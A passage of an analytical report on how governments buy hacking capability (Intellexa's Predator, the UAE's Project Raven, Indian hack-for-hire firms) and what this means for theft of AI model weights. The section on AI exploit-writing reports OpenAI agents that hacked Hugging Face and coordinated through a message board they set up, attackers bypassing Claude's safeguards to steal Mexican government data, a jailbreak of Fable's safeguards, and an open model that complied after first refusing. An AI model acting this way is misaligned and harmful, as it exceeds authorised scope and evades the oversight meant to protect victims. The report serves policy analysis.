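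Nobody has confirmed an infection. The American targets who answered the Post's questions said they had never seen the links or did not believe they had clicked on them. McCaul's spokeswoman said staff ran his Twitter account, so a click would probably have exposed an aide's phone first. But Google's researchers opened the links on test devices and infected an Android phone with the first stage of the malware. The malware exploited a Chrome flaw previously unknown to Google, which fixed it within days.

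If the customer's version of Predator had the same regional check as the Egyptian sample, it would have stopped installing on most Americans' phones. Citizen Lab calls this check rudimentary because it depends on a setting that users can change at any time. A foreign engineer's phone in California would pass the check if it were still set to their home country, although Predator's servers may also check its location by IP address.

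Before this campaign, the known commercial spyware attacks on American officials had targeted people serving abroad. In March 2023 the US government said such spyware had been used against at least 50 of its officials in ten countries. The Twitter campaign shows that a customer was willing to go after people in Washington, though its spyware may not have been able to infect their devices.

The campaign was also careless, despite Intellexa's training and support. Anyone could see the links, and because vendors often charge per infection, a stranger's click could have wasted an infection the customer had paid for. A person familiar with Google's investigation suggested that a public reply might seem less suspicious than an unexpected text message, but John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab thought an inexperienced operator was a more likely explanation.

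The mistake probably hurt other customers, because a vendor's customers share both the cost of exploits and the risk that one of them will get those exploits discovered. The Chrome flaw became useless to anyone else who relied on it, and researchers used the campaign to identify new customer countries. After journalists contacted the companies, Cytrox took offline more than half of its active servers for distributing the spyware over a single weekend.

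### How strong the link to Vietnam is

The evidence that the links led to Predator is very strong. Amnesty International, Citizen Lab and Google each connected the links to Intellexa's servers. Amnesty International points out that only someone with access to a customer's Predator system could have created valid one-time links, so the operator was a customer or someone working closely with one.

The case against Vietnam is more circumstantial. The account's first tweet, in 2020, was in Vietnamese. One of its domains shared a server with imitations of two Vietnamese websites, one of them the immigration department's. The targets fit Vietnam's interests unusually well. The European Commission had given Vietnam a "yellow card" warning over illegal fishing in 2017, and the account asked a Spanish fisheries academic how to get rid of the warning. At the time of the attacks, Vietnam was also negotiating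 a closer partnership with the United States, which the two governments announced in September 2023.

The sales records strengthen this evidence. Besides the 2020 contract, Amnesty International found shipping records for $8.5 million of equipment that reached a state-owned Vietnamese company in November 2021. The company handles imports for the Ministry of Public Security, and the shipment included a "mobile smartphone monitoring module". Nexa, the French group that arranged the contract as Intellexa's partner, said that in 2021 it ended all its contracts for offensive technology before any became operational, and kept only the cybersecurity part of the Vietnamese deal. It did not answer a follow-up question about the shipment. If the two-year licence started when the equipment arrived, it would have covered the whole Twitter campaign, but the records don't give a start date.

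Google told journalists that it believed the campaign was "associated with a government actor in Vietnam". Amnesty International was more cautious, concluding that the operator had close links to Vietnam and may have been acting for its authorities or for interest groups. The Washington Post attributed the campaign to Vietnamese government agents. The Vietnamese government declined to comment. It was probably behind the campaign, but no public evidence identifies the agency or the people who ran the account.

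Vietnam already had some hacking capability. Security companies have long tracked Ocean Lotus, a hacking group that attacks Vietnamese dissidents, foreign governments and companies, and Facebook traced it to an IT firm in Vietnam. A country with capable hackers of its own can evidently still find it worth paying for access to phones.

### Fifteen zero-days

Google has tied Intellexa to 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days it has tracked since 2021, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Intellexa Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with Spyware* (2025). Google considers Intellexa one of the industry's most prolific users of zero-days, perhaps the most prolific. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) says that Intellexa packaged five Chrome and Android zero-days in 2021 and sold the resulting tools to at least eight governments, including those of Egypt, Greece, Serbia and Spain.

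Intellexa may have bought some of these flaws rather than found them, but it seems to have been good at replacing exploits once they were discovered. Google fixed the Chrome flaw from the Twitter campaign in spring 2023, and by September an Intellexa customer was using the three iPhone zero-days in Egypt.

By then the US government had put Intellexa on a trade blacklist, and it imposed sanctions on Dilian the following March. In December 2025 Google reported that Intellexa was "evading restrictions and thriving". Google warned several hundred accounts that Intellexa's customers had targeted since 2023 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted*, 2025). It named seven countries as examples, all in Asia or Africa, including Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia. Google did not say how many of the attacks succeeded.

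Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, identified another firm that had helped ship Intellexa's products to customers, and found signs of continuing Predator activity in several countries. Customers still delivered Predator mainly through one-time links, which they now usually sent over encrypted messaging apps. In the summer of 2025, for example, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received one on WhatsApp from an unknown number. Google had also seen a few customers use malicious advertisements, and its partners closed the advertising accounts of companies Intellexa had set up for this purpose.

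It would be harder to warn an AI developer's staff about Predator links in private messages than about those in public tweets. Researchers found the Gordon account by searching for known Predator domains. They can't search WhatsApp or Signal this way, so the public record probably includes only a small share of the links customers have sent.

### What Intellexa's staff could see

A customer that wants to keep an operation secret also has to trust its vendor. In a leaked training video from mid-2023, an Intellexa instructor connects to a customer's Predator system using TeamViewer, a remote-access program. The TeamViewer window lists at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Eagle, Falcon and Phoenix. When a staff member asks whether this is a test system, the instructor replies that it is a live "customer environment".

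The staff then spend about half an hour looking through the system's logs. The logs record a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the link, the target's IP address and the phone's software versions. Amnesty International saw no sign that the customer had approved the connection. The remote computer also had a login page open for the dashboard where the customer chooses targets and reads stolen data, with a username already filled in. Amnesty International concluded that staff could reach the most sensitive parts of the system, though the video does not show anyone logging in to the dashboard or reading a victim's messages.

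Spyware suppliers need some access to repair faults. A supplier quoted in *Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims* said that customers allow TeamViewer connections only for as long as necessary and supervise the work. Amnesty International accepts that the video does not prove Intellexa could reach every customer at all times. But Intellexa bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty counted seven likely active customers that September, which suggests remote access was routine.

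For a government planning to steal from an AI developer, this is a serious drawback. Vendor staff might recognise the target and warn someone, or the company might cut the customer off to avoid trouble with Washington. Staff who could reach the stolen data could copy valuable research and sell it to another customer. A vendor may also expose its customers by accident. Amnesty International used the domains and the infection attempt visible in the training video to identify the customer code-named Eagle as Kazakhstan.

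A careful buyer could insist on approving every connection the vendor makes, or keep the vendor out and accept slower repairs. Other buyers may not know how much their vendor can see, or may not care. Intellexa recorded its training video around the time of the Twitter campaign. Whatever access it had to the system of the customer behind that campaign, the company did not stop the customer from publicly posting links aimed at members of Congress.

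## Project Raven: the United Arab Emirates hired foreign operators

A government that does not want a vendor's staff to see its targets can hire hackers and run its own operations. The United Arab Emirates did this in Project Raven, a surveillance programme in which former US intelligence officers worked alongside Emirati operatives. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of the programme largely on press reports, some of which drew on interviews with former employees.

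Until 2008 the UAE could do little hacking of its own. That year Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism coordinator, helped set up the country's first cyber surveillance agency through his consulting company. In 2010 the government brought in CyberPoint, the American contractor behind Project Raven. In 2016 it moved the programme to DarkMatter, an Emirati company with close ties to the country's signals intelligence agency, and several CyberPoint employees went to work there.

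### Who did what

The Emirati government reportedly supplied a list of targets. CyberPoint's American employees looked for weaknesses in each target, wrote or bought the software to break in, and helped with the monitoring. Emirati operatives carried out the operation itself. The Americans also taught them US espionage methods. A Pegasus customer would not learn these methods from using the product, which involves entering a phone number and pressing "Install".

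The programme's targets included dissidents in the UAE and abroad. Former DarkMatter employees said the company also targeted journalists, human rights activists and Citizen Lab. Under DarkMatter, the programme began targeting US citizens, and Emirati staff ran those operations without telling their American colleagues. The FBI investigated current and former employees over the transfer of classified US surveillance techniques, according to a Reuters report that DeSombre and colleagues cite. DarkMatter's founder denied that the company did any "offensive hacking".

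Hiring people directly therefore didn't remove the risk that someone would object to a target. The Emiratis dealt with that risk by withholding information from their employees, which was possible only because they could by then run at least some operations themselves. Developing that ability had taken about six years of working with CyberPoint. By 2025 Google was tracing some zero-day attacks to state-sponsored groups in the UAE, so the country probably kept some of the skill it had paid for.

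The UAE also kept buying from vendors. DarkMatter reportedly both bought exploits and looked for flaws itself, and the UAE was a Pegasus customer. Citizen Lab linked the country to one of four Pegasus operators that attacked the phones of 36 Al Jazeera journalists and staff in 2020.

Emirati officials reportedly saw DarkMatter as a way around the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of sensitive technology. The agreement covers some hacking technology but not the skills of people who move to Abu Dhabi.

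### Why states struggle to build hacking forces

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command. Only a few actively conduct cyber operations, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to ETH Zurich researcher Max Smeets, whose book Nakayama (2023) reviewed in *No shortcuts*. Smeets explains the difference by what a cyber force needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation.

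Max Smeets considers people the most important part of a cyber force, and most of the jobs he lists in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022) don't involve writing exploits. Someone has to test the software, maintain the systems, register accounts and choose targets. Analysts have to make sense of the stolen data, and some of them need to know the country or organisation under attack. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, he said that some countries expect a six-week training course to be enough, while others have concluded that training takes at least a year. Skills also fade if people don't use them.

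Exploits, by contrast, are "perhaps the least important component". Most operations use flaws that the software's maker already knows about, because many organisations are slow to install fixes. Rob Joyce, who then ran the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. DeSombre and colleagues say that ToTok, a messaging app that security researchers linked to DarkMatter, passed users' conversations, contacts and locations to the UAE government without exploiting any flaw. People installed the app themselves, and it had about five million Android downloads.

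Joyce advised knowing a network better than its owner does. That can mean knowing which machines are connected to the internet, how they are set up and what the owner's security software will detect. Britain's GCHQ, for instance, kept a database of computers used by engineers and system administrators around the world, because these people manage networks and can reach a lot of data. Smeets also describes how GCHQ attacked the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom, moving deeper into its systems in stages over 2010 and 2011. An attacker seeking model weights would probably have to do something similar, starting with the staff who run the servers.

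Infrastructure includes the servers and web domains used in an operation, and the facilities used to prepare for one. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US election. A cyber range, a simulated network where operators practise, costs much more. Smeets told the podcast that many European ranges cost a few million and replicate a real network only in a very limited way, while the US Army was investing about a billion in one.

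Organisation matters partly because it determines how much practice people get. Many military commands are not allowed to operate in peacetime, so their staff never do the work they trained for. The Dutch cyber command had never deployed independently, although the Netherlands has a well-respected intelligence service that hacks regularly.

An operation can also fail at any stage. The attackers may not get in, the defenders may notice them, or a badly configured server may expose it. If an operation has five stages and each works 80% of the time, about a third of attempts will succeed.

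Smeets mainly explains why military commands struggle to disrupt an enemy's systems at a chosen moment. He compares this to stealing a handbag from a particular moving car at two in the afternoon, which is much harder than smashing the window of any parked car on a dark street. Stealing from an AI developer falls between the two. The thief has to target one of a handful of companies, but can try for months and take whatever opportunity comes up. An intelligence service can also practise in peacetime, and an authoritarian government can do without many of the lawyers on Smeets's list.

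### What a government can hire

Others think the market can fill most of these gaps, as the NCSC's 2023 warning about commercial hacking tools implied. DeSombre and colleagues argue this in more detail, dividing what companies sell into exploits, malware, command and control (the servers and software that direct an attack), operational management, and training. The last two seem the hardest parts of Smeets's list to buy. NSO provided extensive training but did the least operational management, because its customers chose their own targets. DarkMatter was closely involved in targeting. For example, after press reports about the company, its employees listed people connected with the story as possible targets. Hack-for-hire firms do even more of the work for their customers.

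The market seems to explain phone surveillance well. One iPhone is much like another, so a vendor can solve the technical problem once and sell the solution to everyone. The customer, often a security service watching its own citizens, already knows the language and the people. Smeets's account better explains what happens when the customer's own part of the work gets harder. The Predator operator who posted links in public Twitter replies had an exploit for a flaw unknown to Google, but no infection has been confirmed.

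Company networks vary much more than phones do, so intruders have to learn each network's layout as they go. A rich government can hire experienced foreigners who can do this, but it also needs managers who can direct them and a reason for them to stay. Project Raven shows that a government can build such an organisation in several years. However, the targets DeSombre and colleagues describe were mostly dissidents, journalists and activists, so the project is weak evidence that a hired team could get through a leading AI company's defences.

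### AI models that write exploits

When the UAE started Project Raven, a government that wanted new exploits had to either buy them or find people who could write them. AI models can now do much of this work. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. The model could also combine several flaws into an exploit chain.

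OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that 588 of the Linux flaws were new. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same research setup, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a separate test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw.

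The Linux exploits give full control of a machine, but only to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. An attacker with an employee's stolen login could use one to take over a server, and a team with hundreds of these exploits would not have to worry much if a patch disabled one.

Models are also getting better at the later stages of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute tests them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a company network. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. A version of Mythos completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

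Spending more on computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power they used during the attack produced about the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off. This suits a government with more money than skilled staff, though each further improvement costs ten times as much as the last.

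These tests leave out some of the hardest parts of a real break-in. The attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. A human team that is easy to detect may lose its access to an AI developer's network within hours, and AISI's results don't show whether a model would be harder to detect.

There is less evidence from real attacks. Daily Sabah's *Whom will the militarization of AI serve?*, an opinion article, says attackers bypassed Claude's safeguards and used the model to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government networks in December 2025 and January 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was still investigating how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees said the agents had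 set up a message board where they left information about flaws they had found. This is a simple version of the coordination a human hacking team needs.

### Who may use them

A mid-tier government cannot get the strongest of these models just by signing up. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of approved security customers, Anthropic limits Mythos to organisations it has vetted, and Google has a similar programme for an unrestricted version of Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

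The models underlying the public versions can be just as capable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same model, except that Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Such restrictions can make a large difference. Axios reports that in OpenAI's tests, the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced hacking work, while the general GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%.

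Safeguards can fail, and on June 12, 2026, the US government responded to that possibility by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It thought the demonstration it had seen was minor, but suspected that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak.

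Two weeks later, the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" US firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government had lifted the controls by July 1, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

Some foreign organisations do have access. In June Anthropic extended its programme for defenders to about 150 more organisations in at least fifteen countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A government could try to gain access through a local company that passes the vetting. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as locked out and suggests aligning with the United States or China as one option. Middle powers could also offer an AI company energy, public data or preferential treatment in return for its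 best models. That would be another way for a state to buy a hacking capability it cannot build, although the company could withdraw it at any time.

Open-weight models are easier to get, because anyone can download them, and their developers can't monitor or withdraw the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again. A long run on the simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

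If that gap held, a downloadable equivalent of April's Mythos would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its results, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. GLM-5.2 also stalled well before the end of the simulated attack.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting access to the best models no longer makes much sense. That seems too strong. A delay of a few months gives companies time to find flaws with the better models and fix them first, as Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws OpenAI reported. A government would be at a disadvantage against a developer whose model is several months newer, but it would do better against organisations that install fixes slowly.

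### Which jobs AI can take over

AI could already replace many of the people who find flaws and write exploits, which is the part of the work Smeets considers least important. But it can also help with jobs for which he thinks skilled people are scarcer. In the interview, which predates the 2026 models, Smeets said that criminals were using AI to understand large amounts of stolen data, some of it in languages they didn't speak. A government that had infected an AI researcher's phone could use AI to go through thousands of technical messages, and would need fewer AI experts to work out which ones mattered.

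Someone would still have to set up the servers and false identities, find out where a developer keeps its weights, and decide when a further step is worth the risk of discovery. An experienced operator would probably get much more out of an AI agent than a beginner would. The most likely result for now is that a mid-tier state could do with a small group of good hackers what used to take a much larger one. RAND's 2024 estimate of 100 people for an OC4 operation (one at the level of many state intelligence agencies) may already be too high.

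The choice of model also affects secrecy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos for 30 days to monitor for misuse, so a government that used it to attack an AI developer would leave a record with a company in the same industry. A government that ran a model on its own computers would leave no such record, and it would need fewer foreign employees, who might later talk to reporters as several of DarkMatter's did.

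## Appin and BellTroX: Indian firms that break into accounts for clients

The United Arab Emirates spent years building Project Raven, but a client who only wants to read someone's email can pay a hack-for-hire firm a few thousand dollars. The best-documented of these firms are in India, and several grew out of Appin, a New Delhi company that began by offering programming classes. It is less clear that these firms serve governments, since most of their known clients were private investigators working for companies, wealthy individuals or one side in a lawsuit.

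### From programming classes to hacking

In December 2003, Rajat Khare, a 20-year-old computer science student, and some school friends came up with the idea for Appin. Reuters' *How An Indian Startup Hacked The World* (2023) describes what the company became, drawing on thousands of company emails and interviews with dozens of former employees. Appin added cybersecurity courses and, by 2007, a consultancy that helped Indian organisations protect themselves. Indian officials then wanted help breaking into computers and email accounts, so Appin set up a team of hackers in a subsidiary called Appin Software Security. Some early recruits worked in military-run safe houses, out of sight of their colleagues.

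Appin lost much of this government work. Two former executives, a former hacker and a former Indian intelligence official said the company had been secretly reselling material it stole for one Indian agency to another. Several agencies found out and cancelled their contracts, and Appin turned to private clients.

In February 2013 the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor discovered that hackers had stolen as many as 66,000 emails from its chief executive, two personal assistants and a senior lawyer. Three months later the security company Norman Shark publicly linked the theft to Appin. Appin denied wrongdoing, but its web presence faded over the following months. Its former holding company changed its name three times and has been called Sunkissed Organic Farms since 2017.

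By then former Appin employees had started their own firms. One of them, Sumit Gupta, registered BellTroX in May 2013 at the age of 24, and another firm, CyberRoot, registered within a few months. Reuters' *How mercenary hackers sway litigation battles* (2022) reports that Appin, BellTroX and CyberRoot shared staff and computer infrastructure. Cameras recorded workers' keystrokes in BellTroX's office, which former employees compared to a cheap call centre. By 2016 the firm had dozens of workers, some earning as little as 25,000 rupees a month, then about $370.

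In early 2013, Gupta broke into the email accounts of executives at Ocean Avenue, a company in a legal fight with the diet-shake distributor ViSalus. ViSalus's security director, Carlo Pacileo, had hired a private investigator, Nathan Moser, who knew Gupta. Pacileo and Moser pleaded guilty to computer crimes. The US Department of Justice indicted Gupta in California in 2015, but American authorities never caught him, and BellTroX stayed in business for years after the indictment.

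### How a job works

In 2022 undercover reporters posed as British corporate investigators and asked Indian hackers how they worked. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry*, one of these hackers, Tej Singh Rathore, describes his method. He first spends up to a month studying the target. He uses software to collect scraps of information about the person's family, relationships and holidays, and watches when they are usually online on WhatsApp.

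The hacker then emails the target, posing as someone the target might want to hear from. To hack the owner of a small London brewery in 2020, Rathore pretended to be an Italian businessman who wanted to buy a 40% stake. Such emails often lead to a fake version of a familiar login page, where the target types in a password. Rathore often gives the password to the client, who can then read the target's email and open their calendar, contacts and stored files. For clients who would rather not log in themselves, Rathore offers to film the mailbox, opening every message and attachment.

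Rathore told the reporters he had hacked more than 500 accounts, then lowered the figure to 100 when they asked for comment, saying "I was blowing my own trumpet." His numbers are therefore unreliable, but his description of the method is more credible because it matches records from Appin and BellTroX.

Appin's clients ordered hacks through a website once called My Commando, where they named a target, followed the hackers' progress and downloaded the stolen data. They could also suggest how to lure the target. In 2012 a client using the alias "Jim H" wanted the corporate email of Kristi Rogers, an executive at the London security company Aegis, whose husband chaired the US House Intelligence Committee. Jim H proposed sending her an invitation to a Rotary Club event or a gala dinner. Appin soon said it had broken into Aegis's network, though Reuters could not verify whether it had got into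 Rogers's account.

A client who knows the target well can help make the phishing messages more convincing. A government trying to steal from an AI developer could tell the hackers which researchers to target, which conferences they attend and whose emails they would open without much thought.

### What clients paid

Prices seem to have changed little in a decade. Matthias Willenbrink, a German private investigator, paid Appin about $3,000 in 2012 and had the target's communications within three days. A former BellTroX executive said Gupta could charge a few thousand dollars per account, and up to $20,000 for "priority" targets. Rathore gave a range of $3,000 to $20,000, and another hacker, Utkarsh Bhargava, charged $10,000 to $15,000 per job.

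Jochi Gómez, a newspaper publisher in the Dominican Republic, said he paid Appin $5,000 to $10,000 a month in 2011. He ordered attempts to break into the email accounts of more than 200 prominent Dominicans, including the president.

NSO charged European governments $7 million to hack 15 phones at a time. The same money would have paid for break-ins to 350 accounts at BellTroX's top price. Pegasus gives its customer much more, and it doesn't depend on fooling anyone, but many governments that could not afford it could easily pay for break-ins to a few mailboxes. A typical job looks like what RAND calls an OC2 operation, the level of one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000.

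Some of these hackers also wanted to sell phone spyware. Bhargava claimed to be using Pegasus for paying clients and sent the undercover reporters some code. Etienne Maynier, a researcher at Amnesty International, confirmed that it was "deconstructed" Pegasus code but said a hacker would still have to repackage it and build a system to receive the stolen data. NSO denied that its code had leaked. Even with a working copy of the spyware, Bhargava would have needed exploits to install it on current phones.

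### The links that exposed Dark Basin

The fullest picture of BellTroX's targets comes from a mistake the hackers made in disguising their links. In 2017 a journalist who had received phishing emails asked Citizen Lab for help. The emails used a link shortener, which replaces a long web address with a short one and hides where the link goes. The hackers ran their own shorteners, using free software that gave each new link the next code in a sequence, so anyone who had one link could work out the others.

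Citizen Lab named the group Dark Basin, and its 2020 report *Dark Basin* explains how the researchers used this flaw. Over 16 months they found 28 of the group's shorteners and ran a script that stepped through the codes. It uncovered 27,591 phishing links, many containing the target's email address.

There were far fewer targets than links, because the group sent some people more than a hundred phishing attempts. Citizen Lab puts the total at thousands of individuals and hundreds of institutions on six continents. Finance was the most heavily targeted industry in its sample. One large set of targets was hedge funds, short sellers and journalists looking into Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020. Lawyers and energy companies were also frequent targets, and the group went after judges, prosecutors, members of parliament and senior elected officials too. Some of the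 private individuals it targeted were going through a divorce.

In the United States, Dark Basin targeted campaigners for net neutrality and groups that accused ExxonMobil of hiding what it knew about climate change. The hackers sent the climate campaigners messages disguised as news alerts about ExxonMobil, and emails that appeared to come from colleagues or lawyers. They also targeted relatives, including at least one campaigner's child.

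Citizen Lab couldn't measure how often the phishing worked, but it clearly worked sometimes. The hackers used a stolen internal email as bait for other people, which they could only have got by breaking into someone's account. The campaigners also suspected a break-in after a private invitation to a January 2016 meeting reached two newspapers. All but two of the invitation's original recipients were Dark Basin targets.

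Citizen Lab linked Dark Basin to BellTroX with "high confidence", partly because BellTroX employees were careless. They tested the hackers' link shorteners with personal documents, including a CV. One person who claimed to work at BellTroX posted a guide to making a fake Facebook login page, with a screenshot showing an address that also appeared in a Dark Basin link. In 2014 the same email address was the registered contact for both BellTroX's website and a domain that hosted files matching Dark Basin's phishing pages. The hackers also sent their emails during Indian working hours and named some of their shorteners after Indian festivals, but this is much weaker evidence because it would fit any firm in India.

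Separate records support this conclusion. Two email providers gave Reuters data on more than 80,000 emails that Indian hackers had sent to 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020. Analysts at Google, LinkedIn and the security company Mandiant linked the activity to Appin, BellTroX and CyberRoot.

These records mostly show whom the hackers attacked, not whose mail they read. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism says Citizen Lab found evidence that BellTroX hacked more than 10,000 accounts. That figure seems to come from Reuters' *Obscure Indian cyber firm spied on politicians, investors worldwide* (2020), which says only that BellTroX offered to help clients spy on that many accounts over seven years.

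### Who the clients were

Citizen Lab first suspected that a government was behind Dark Basin. It changed its mind after finding that the targets were often all on one side of a lawsuit, business deal or political campaign, and that these disputes were largely unrelated.

More than a year of My Commando logs showed 70 clients from the United States, Britain, Switzerland and elsewhere, most of them private investigators. Reuters identified 35 legal cases since 2013 in which Indian hackers tried to get documents from one side or the other. The hackers tried to break into the inboxes of about 1,000 lawyers at 108 firms.

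Governments have been among the victims. In a $1.5 billion arbitration case over Nigerian oil fields, BellTroX repeatedly tried to hack Oluwasina Ogungbade, a lawyer for the Nigerian government. In 2017 someone sent the arbitrators damaging documents from an email account in his name. Ogungbade said hackers had stolen the documents and set up the account. Reuters could not find out who ordered the hack.

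The evidence often doesn't show who ultimately paid for the hacking. A client may hire a law firm, which hires a private investigator, who hires the hackers. The hacking firm's records then identify only the investigator. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private detective, pleaded guilty in New York to charges connected with hiring Indian hackers, and US prosecutors said he worked for numerous clients they did not name. A government could use the same kind of middleman, so it is hard to tell how many of the firms' clients were states.

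### How strong the evidence for government clients is

The evidence is strongest for India itself. Two former Appin executives, a former hacker and a former senior Indian intelligence official said the company worked for India's foreign and domestic intelligence services. Reuters saw stolen passwords and keystroke records from Pakistani officials. A former American security official said the US National Security Agency began watching Appin around 2009, after seeing it hack important Pakistani targets. An undated company memo describes stealing information about missiles and radar from Chinese military computers, but Reuters could not confirm this. The Indian agencies did not respond to Reuters' questions.

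These sources are varied enough that Appin very likely did work for the Indian government. But India was hiring a domestic company, and its agencies could put the hackers in military safe houses. A foreign government would have had much less control.

Bhargava told the undercover reporters that an earlier employer had ordered him to attack government ministries in Turkey, Pakistan, Egypt and Cambodia on India's behalf. His claim is much weaker evidence, since he was trying to win business. He later said he worked only in cyber defence.

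Accusations against Qatar have attracted more attention. A former Appin employee told the undercover reporters that Qatar had been a customer, which Qatar denies. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a leaked database showed Aditya Jain, a hacker trained at Appin, attacking Qatar's critics. Appin's own victims included Peter Hargitay, a consultant who had worked on Australia's bid to host the 2022 World Cup, which went to Qatar. An expert traced that hack to a server near Zurich airport, and the billing records named Rajat Khare as the customer. This is good evidence against Appin, but it doesn't show who paid for the hack. An Appin employee told Hargitay's son that an American private investigator had ordered it, and the family never learned who the investigator's client was.

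According to a case at London's High Court, Nick Del Rosso, a former British police officer turned private investigator, paid CyberRoot $1 million to hack opponents of Ras al Khaimah, one of the UAE's seven emirates. CyberRoot said the payment was for cybersecurity and other computer services, and Del Rosso denies commissioning any hacking.

Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* describes a group of Indian hackers that often phished government, healthcare and telecoms organisations in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain. Google did not name a client. A rival government would want access to these organisations' mailboxes, and a company bidding for a contract might too.

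Apart from India, no government has a well-established record of hiring these firms, and the best leads all involve the Gulf. This reflects the limits of what outsiders can prove more than the limits of what a government could buy. The firms were willing to work for divorcing spouses and newspaper publishers and had little reason to turn away a state.

### Denials and legal action

Khare's lawyers say that he never operated or supported a hack-for-hire business and that Appin taught students to prevent hacking. They said that a 2010 company presentation that boasted of hacking businessmen was forged, or at least doctored. To check Appin's communications, Reuters had consulted 15 people, including former Appin hackers and investigators who had commissioned hacks. The security company SentinelOne looked for digital alterations in the material and found none.

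Authorities in at least four countries investigated Appin, but none charged Khare with hacking. The FBI's investigation led to convictions only on the client side. A private investigator pleaded guilty to computer hacking and said in an affidavit that he had hired Appin. The person who had hired him also pleaded guilty, and both received probation. CyberRoot says it has never done anything illegal, and Gupta said in 2020 that he had only given private detectives "a little technical support".

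In December 2023 Reuters took its investigation offline after a preliminary order from a Delhi court. 404 Media's *Reuters takes down blockbuster hacker for hire investigation after Indian court order* reports no sign of errors in the article. SentinelOne also withdrew its study of Appin, *Elephant Hunting*, but stated on the study's page that it stood by the findings. The study had linked much of the current hacking by Indian groups to Appin and its former staff, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Dive Into Activities of Indian Hack-for-Hire Firm Appin*.

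A group called the Association of Appin Training Centers then asked other publishers to remove their coverage. In a message reproduced by EFF, an American digital rights group, the association wrongly told the technology site Techdirt that the Reuters article relied "solely on interviews". The article also drew on thousands of emails. Techdirt refused the request, but others complied. According to Techdirt's *Lawmakers Ask Lutnick To Blacklist Appin*, Reuters eventually persuaded the court to reverse its order and then republished the article. The association's case against Reuters continues.

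### The September 2026 letter

On September 9, 2026, Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Sheldon Whitehouse and Republican Representative Pat Harrigan wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to put Sunkissed Organic Farms and its subsidiaries, BellTroX and CyberRoot, on the Entity List (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). The list is a trade blacklist that includes NSO, and the lawmakers want to cut off the firms' access to American software, cloud services and cybersecurity tools.

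The letter goes further than the public evidence. It says the hackers stole data from "thousands of Americans and U.S. companies", but the published records mainly show attempts, and nobody knows how many succeeded. It also presents the targeting of a former House Intelligence Committee chairman's family as evidence of work for Qatar. *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (Starks, 2026) identifies the family member as Kristi Rogers. In the Appin logs, Jim H said he wanted her email for a security contractor competing with Aegis for a $480 million US Army contract. He may have been lying, and Reuters never learned who he was, but its account of the logs doesn't mention Qatar.

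Sunkissed, CyberRoot and the Commerce Department did not respond to requests for comment, and reporters could not reach BellTroX, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call on American government to blacklist three Indian hack-for-hire firms* (2026). Qatar's government did not immediately respond to Starks.

Techdirt expects a listing to make the hacking harder and more expensive. The effect could be modest, because phishing needs much less American technology than developing spyware. Dark Basin used free software and sent some of its emails from ordinary Gmail accounts. The people involved have also changed company names before.

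### Phishing a company that uses security keys

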